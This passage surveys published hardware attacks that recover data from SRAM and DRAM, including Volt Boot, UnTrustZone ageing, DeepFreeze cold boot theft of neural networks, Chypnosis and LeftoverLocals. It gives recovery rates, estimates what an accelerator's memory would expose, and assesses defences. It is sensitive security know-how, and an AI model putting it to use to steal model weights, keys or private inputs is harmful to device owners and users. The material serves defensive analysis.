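Switching off an SRAM block normally erases it. The two inverters in each cell hold a bit only while they have power, and the small charge left on them leaks away almost at once. When power returns, tiny manufacturing differences determine which inverter switches on first, so the cell settles at a 0 or a 1 regardless of the old data.

DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and loses it more slowly than SRAM does. In a cold boot attack, an attacker chills the memory, restarts the computer with other software and reads what is left. SRAM inside a processor resists this attack. Mahmod and Hicks (2025), in *SRAM Has No Chill*, chilled a Raspberry Pi 4 to as low as −40°C and cut its power for a few milliseconds. About half the bits in its SRAM cache were wrong afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

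Designers have relied on this difference. The *Technical Perspective* published with the article explains that systems with encrypted DRAM keep the key on the chip, in SRAM or registers, because their designers assume that both lose their contents as soon as the power goes off.

### Volt Boot

Volt Boot, which Mahmod and Hicks first described in 2022, recovers data from SRAM by keeping it powered while the rest of the chip restarts. Each power domain has its own supply pins, which connect to capacitors and other parts on the circuit board that are too large to fit on the chip. An attacker who can reach one of those parts connects an outside supply to it at the normal voltage, then cuts the device's main power. The processor stops, but the SRAM stays powered. On the Raspberry Pi 4, the SRAM drew only 8 milliamperes in this state and could keep its data indefinitely. The attacker then restarts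 the device with their own software and copies the memory.

The data is most at risk when the power is cut. Processor cores in the same domain then suddenly draw all their current from the external supply, and if that supply cannot deliver enough, the voltage dips and some cells lose their bits.

| Chip and board | Memory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom BCM2711, Raspberry Pi 4 | First-level caches and vector registers | All data retained |
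| Broadcom BCM2837, Raspberry Pi 3 | First-level caches and vector registers | All data retained |
| NXP i.MX535, evaluation board | 128 KB of internal memory | 2.7% of bits wrong |

Mahmod and Hicks report 100% recovery, which measures how well the cells kept their data, but an attacker may recover less. Their cache tests with perfect recovery used a program running without an operating system. Under Linux, they recovered all of a 4 KB array, but only 86% to 92% of one that filled the 32 KB cache, because other programs had already replaced some of it. They recovered nothing from the second-level caches of the Raspberry Pis because the graphics processor overwrites them during start-up.

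On the NXP chip, start-up code overwrote about 5% of the internal memory. About half of the overwritten bits would match the old ones by chance, so the overwriting accounts for nearly all of the 2.7% error.

The attack has four requirements:

- **Physical access to a running device.** The data must be in the SRAM when the attacker cuts the power.
- **A reachable supply connection.** The attacker needs a contact point for the right power domain.
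- **No clearing at start-up.** Marking cache contents as invalid is not enough, because the bits stay in the cells and debugging instructions can still read them.
- **A way to read the memory.** The attacker must be able to start the device with their own software or use a debugging port. Mahmod and Hicks exclude devices that are permanently locked against new software.

### UnTrustZone

TrustZone, the protected area on Arm chips, can stop Volt Boot. *The Art of SRAM Security*, a dissertation that covers both Volt Boot and UnTrustZone, explains that TrustZone erases a block of protected memory before releasing it to other programs. UnTrustZone can still recover the erased data, because overwriting a cell does not undo the physical ageing of its transistors.

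Mahmod and Hicks explain in *UnTrustZone* how this ageing records a bit. Suppose a cell normally powers on as 1 because one of its inverters switches faster than the other. While the cell holds a 1, a transistor in the faster inverter stays on, which gradually raises the transistor's threshold voltage and slows the inverter. If it slows enough, the other inverter switches first at the next power-on and the cell starts as 0. If the cell holds a 0 instead, the slower inverter ages and the cell becomes more likely to power on as 1. In both cases the cell later tends to power on as the opposite of the value it held, so the attacker reads the power-on state and inverts every bit.

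In normal use, this takes decades. High voltage and heat shorten it to hours or days. The high voltage also freezes the processor, so the data stay in place throughout.

| Target | Time under stress | Bits recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Protected memory holding an AES key, Microchip microcontroller | 16 hours | 97.2% |
| Protected firmware, NXP microcontroller, one device | 24 hours | 87% to 89% |
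| Same firmware, majority vote over three devices | 24 hours each | 95.8% |
| Instruction cache, Raspberry Pi 3 | 120 hours | 79.2% |
| First-level caches, Raspberry Pi 4 | 120 hours | About 93% |

The researchers confirmed the effect on 13 devices from eight manufacturers. Their highest figure, 98%, is for the three NXP devices combined. To reach it, the attacker must have recorded each chip's power-on state before the victim used the chip. Most errors come from cells whose built-in preference is too strong for ageing to reverse.

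An error rate of 2.8% hardly protects an encryption key. About four bits of a 128-bit key would be wrong, and a computer can try all the keys that differ from the recovered one by so few bits in seconds. The same error rate would do much more damage to a stolen neural network. With 8-bit weights, about one weight in five would contain at least one wrong bit. In the tests described earlier, an image classifier trained without weight clipping got most images wrong at a bit error rate of only 1.5%, so a copy from one device would probably be useless without repair.

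A thief with several copies of the same product could do better. If errors fall independently on each device, a majority vote over three devices gives

P(wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.028, the formula predicts an error of about 0.23%. It also predicts about 4.2% for the NXP firmware, which matches the measured result. At 0.23%, an ordinary 8-bit network like the one tested earlier would still work, though noticeably worse than the original.

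### Stealing a model from the host

The model often passes through a host computer's main memory before it reaches the accelerator, so an attacker may not need the accelerator's SRAM. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) used a cold boot attack on a Raspberry Pi that supplied models to an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, the USB accelerator mentioned earlier. They cooled the Pi's memory with a can of compressed air, restarted the Pi with their own software and copied the memory's contents.

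In 100 attacks on each of six small image classifiers, the researchers always recovered the architecture, and they recovered the weights with an error rate of 0.04%. The copied models lost at most 0.5% of the original accuracy. Encrypting the model files made no difference, because the host has to decrypt them before sending the model to the accelerator. The researchers estimated that the equipment cost less than 10 dollars.

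The share of data recovered fell from 99.96% to 62% when the memory was 20 degrees warmer. Repeating the attack on the same device did not help, because the same cells tended to fail each time. On the three NXP microcontrollers, by contrast, each chip had its own set of unreliable cells.

Won and colleagues also tested error rates of up to 1%, as in earlier cold boot attacks. At these rates, the copies lost up to 70% of their accuracy. They repaired these copies by training them to match the original model's answers. With 10,000 unlabelled photographs from a different dataset, the accuracy loss for networks trained on CIFAR-10 fell to between 3% and 8%. The attacker has to query the original device but doesn't need the model's training data. The same repair might work on a model recovered with UnTrustZone, although nobody appears to have tried it.

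### From processors to accelerators

As Lee and colleagues noted in 2025, researchers had demonstrated Volt Boot and UnTrustZone only on general-purpose processors, though both might also work on accelerators. No one seems to have demonstrated either attack on an accelerator running a neural network since then.

The same method should preserve data in accelerators, since they use the same kind of memory cell and often give it a separate power supply. Reading the memory afterwards could be harder, because an accelerator's scratchpad may be accessible only through its driver and firmware, whereas the Arm chips have documented instructions for inspecting their caches. If the firmware clears the scratchpad or refuses to run unsigned code, the attacker cannot recover the preserved data.

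A newer attack avoids the restart. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) rapidly lowered the supply voltage of two 28-nanometre AMD FPGAs to a narrow range in which logic stops switching but SRAM and registers keep their data. They then read bits from the halted chips, either by scanning the silicon with a laser or by measuring how the chip's power wiring responded to radio-frequency signals.

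The researchers targeted secret bits in registers, not a neural network. This is still the closest published result to an attack on an accelerator, because many accelerators are FPGA designs. The attack needs expensive laboratory equipment and, in the scenario the researchers assume, a similar device to practise on.

### What 8 MiB of SRAM would reveal

A model with 4 million 8-bit weights takes up 4 MB, or 48% of the memory in an accelerator with 8 MiB (8,388,608 bytes) of SRAM. If the chip keeps the whole model there, one successful Volt Boot attack exposes all of it, and the rest of the memory may hold the current input and intermediate results.

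A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights takes up 7 GB, and

8,388,608 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.12%

The chip loads a model this large into SRAM one tile at a time, so a complete copy would require at least 835 successful attacks, each recovering a different part. At 16 hours per attack, UnTrustZone would take about a year and a half, and each attack would further age the same cells. An attacker who wants a large model would do better with a cold boot attack on unencrypted DRAM, which could recover far more at once.

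If the DRAM is encrypted, the most valuable data in the SRAM may be the encryption key rather than the weights. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, and an attacker who finds it on the chip may be able to decrypt the other 99.88% of the model.

Private inputs are also small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 150 KB at 8 bits per value, so it could fit in SRAM alongside a tile of a much larger model. For text, the exposure depends on what the chip keeps in SRAM. A typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers stores two sets of 4,096 values per layer for each token (a word or part of a word) it has read. At 8 bits per value, that is 256 KiB per token, so 8 MiB of SRAM could hold this data for only 32 tokens.

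Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how one program could read data that another had left in the fast local memory of some Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination GPUs. The attack required no physical access or voltage changes because the GPUs did not clear this memory between programs.

In a test on an AMD GPU running a 7-billion-parameter language model, the attacker could read about 5.5 MB at a time, far too little to copy the model. But the input to the model's last layer took up only about 4 KB. Because the model was public, the attacker could use that layer's weights to redo its calculation and work out the next piece of the reply. Doing this repeatedly revealed the conversation with only a few errors. The researchers had replaced one of the victim's calculation routines with a more typical one, which made the attack simpler.

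Volt Boot gives the attacker a single snapshot, so an attacker could not use it to follow a conversation in this way. The final-layer input in that snapshot would reveal roughly one token. Medical images and voice recordings are more worrying targets, because one snapshot might contain the whole image or recording.

### Clearing memory at start-up

Volt Boot and UnTrustZone both read the SRAM after a restart, so overwriting all of it before any other software or a debugger can access it stops both attacks. Erasing data at shutdown does not stop them, because an abrupt power cut leaves no time to erase it.

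The main drawback of clearing SRAM at startup is a slower start. Mahmod and Hicks report that an NXP microcontroller needs 640 microseconds to clear 320 KB, which they consider a significant delay for some embedded devices. At that rate, clearing 8 MiB would take about 16 milliseconds. An accelerator that could write 128 bytes per cycle at 1 GHz would clear the same 8 MiB in about 66 microseconds, which few users would notice. Some chips also use the SRAM's power-on state to generate random numbers or as a fingerprint, and would have to read it before clearing the memory.

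Another option is to cut the SRAM's power briefly at every reset using a switch inside the chip. The switch would sit between the supply pin and the cells, so an outside supply could not keep them powered. Mahmod and Hicks consider this impractical for existing processors because it requires new hardware, but an accelerator that already power-gates its SRAM might have most of the circuitry. Cutting the power would stop Volt Boot but not UnTrustZone, which reads the state that appears when the power returns.

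Clearing at reset has limits too. Won and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker might disable it by tampering with the hardware. It also doesn't protect against *Chypnosis*, which never restarts the chip, or against another program reading leftover data while the device stays on. To prevent the latter, Trail of Bits recommends that each GPU program clear the local memory it used before it ends. Users can't easily check that this happens, because a compiler may remove instructions that seem to have no effect.

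Manufacturers can also require signed software at start-up and lock the debugging port, which removes the attacker's usual ways of reading the memory. Both measures make it harder to update simple devices and to investigate failed ones.

### Encrypting data on the chip

If the SRAM held only encrypted data, an attacker who preserved it would still need the key. But arithmetic units work on decrypted values, so the chip would have to decrypt data on nearly every read and encrypt it on every write. The protections on the fault-detecting chip described earlier already greatly increased the energy used per operation, although that chip decrypts only data arriving from DRAM. An accelerator reads its SRAM far more often than its DRAM, so encrypting both would probably use considerably more energy.

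Combining each stored bit with a fixed random mask would need fewer resources than encryption, but long runs of zeros in the data could reveal the mask. With either method, the key or mask must be erased when the attacker cuts the power. On the Raspberry Pis, the vector registers shared a power domain with the caches and also kept their contents through Volt Boot, so a key stored there would have survived along with the data.

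Mitard and colleagues suggest that encrypting SRAM contents would make the data recovered by an earlier laser attack useless. Their own attack reads registers, where a chip may hold the key or the decrypted values. Computing directly on encrypted weights would avoid decryption, but Won and colleagues note that this reduces performance.

### Protecting or merging the supplies

Volt Boot needs a contact point on the circuit board. A manufacturer could bury the connections or move more of the capacitors into the chip's package, but this would make the product more expensive and harder to repair, and it would not stop an attacker willing to take the package apart.

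Voltage limits help more against UnTrustZone, because it has to raise the voltage well above normal. One Nuvoton microcontroller resets its SRAM when the core voltage gets too high, and the Raspberry Pi 3's processor appears to divert the excess current. But these protections act only above a safety margin, and Mahmod and Hicks point out that an attacker can stay below it and apply stress for longer. A lower limit could cause false alarms during ordinary voltage fluctuations.

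A voltage limit would not detect Volt Boot, since the outside supply matches the normal voltage. A detector would have to detect that one domain still has power while the others have none, and it would need its own power to respond. *Chypnosis* shows that such a response can fail, because the voltage drop froze the circuits that should have erased the data. The clock and voltage sensors tested on the FPGAs therefore did not protect the data.

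Removing the separation between domains would increase energy use the most. If the logic can run at 0.6 volts but the SRAM needs 0.8, a shared supply would require the logic to run at 0.8 volts too, which raises its dynamic energy by 78%. Merging only these two supplies might not stop the attack. The first-level caches on both Raspberry Pis already shared a supply with the processor cores, and Volt Boot worked because that supply was separate from the rest of the chip.
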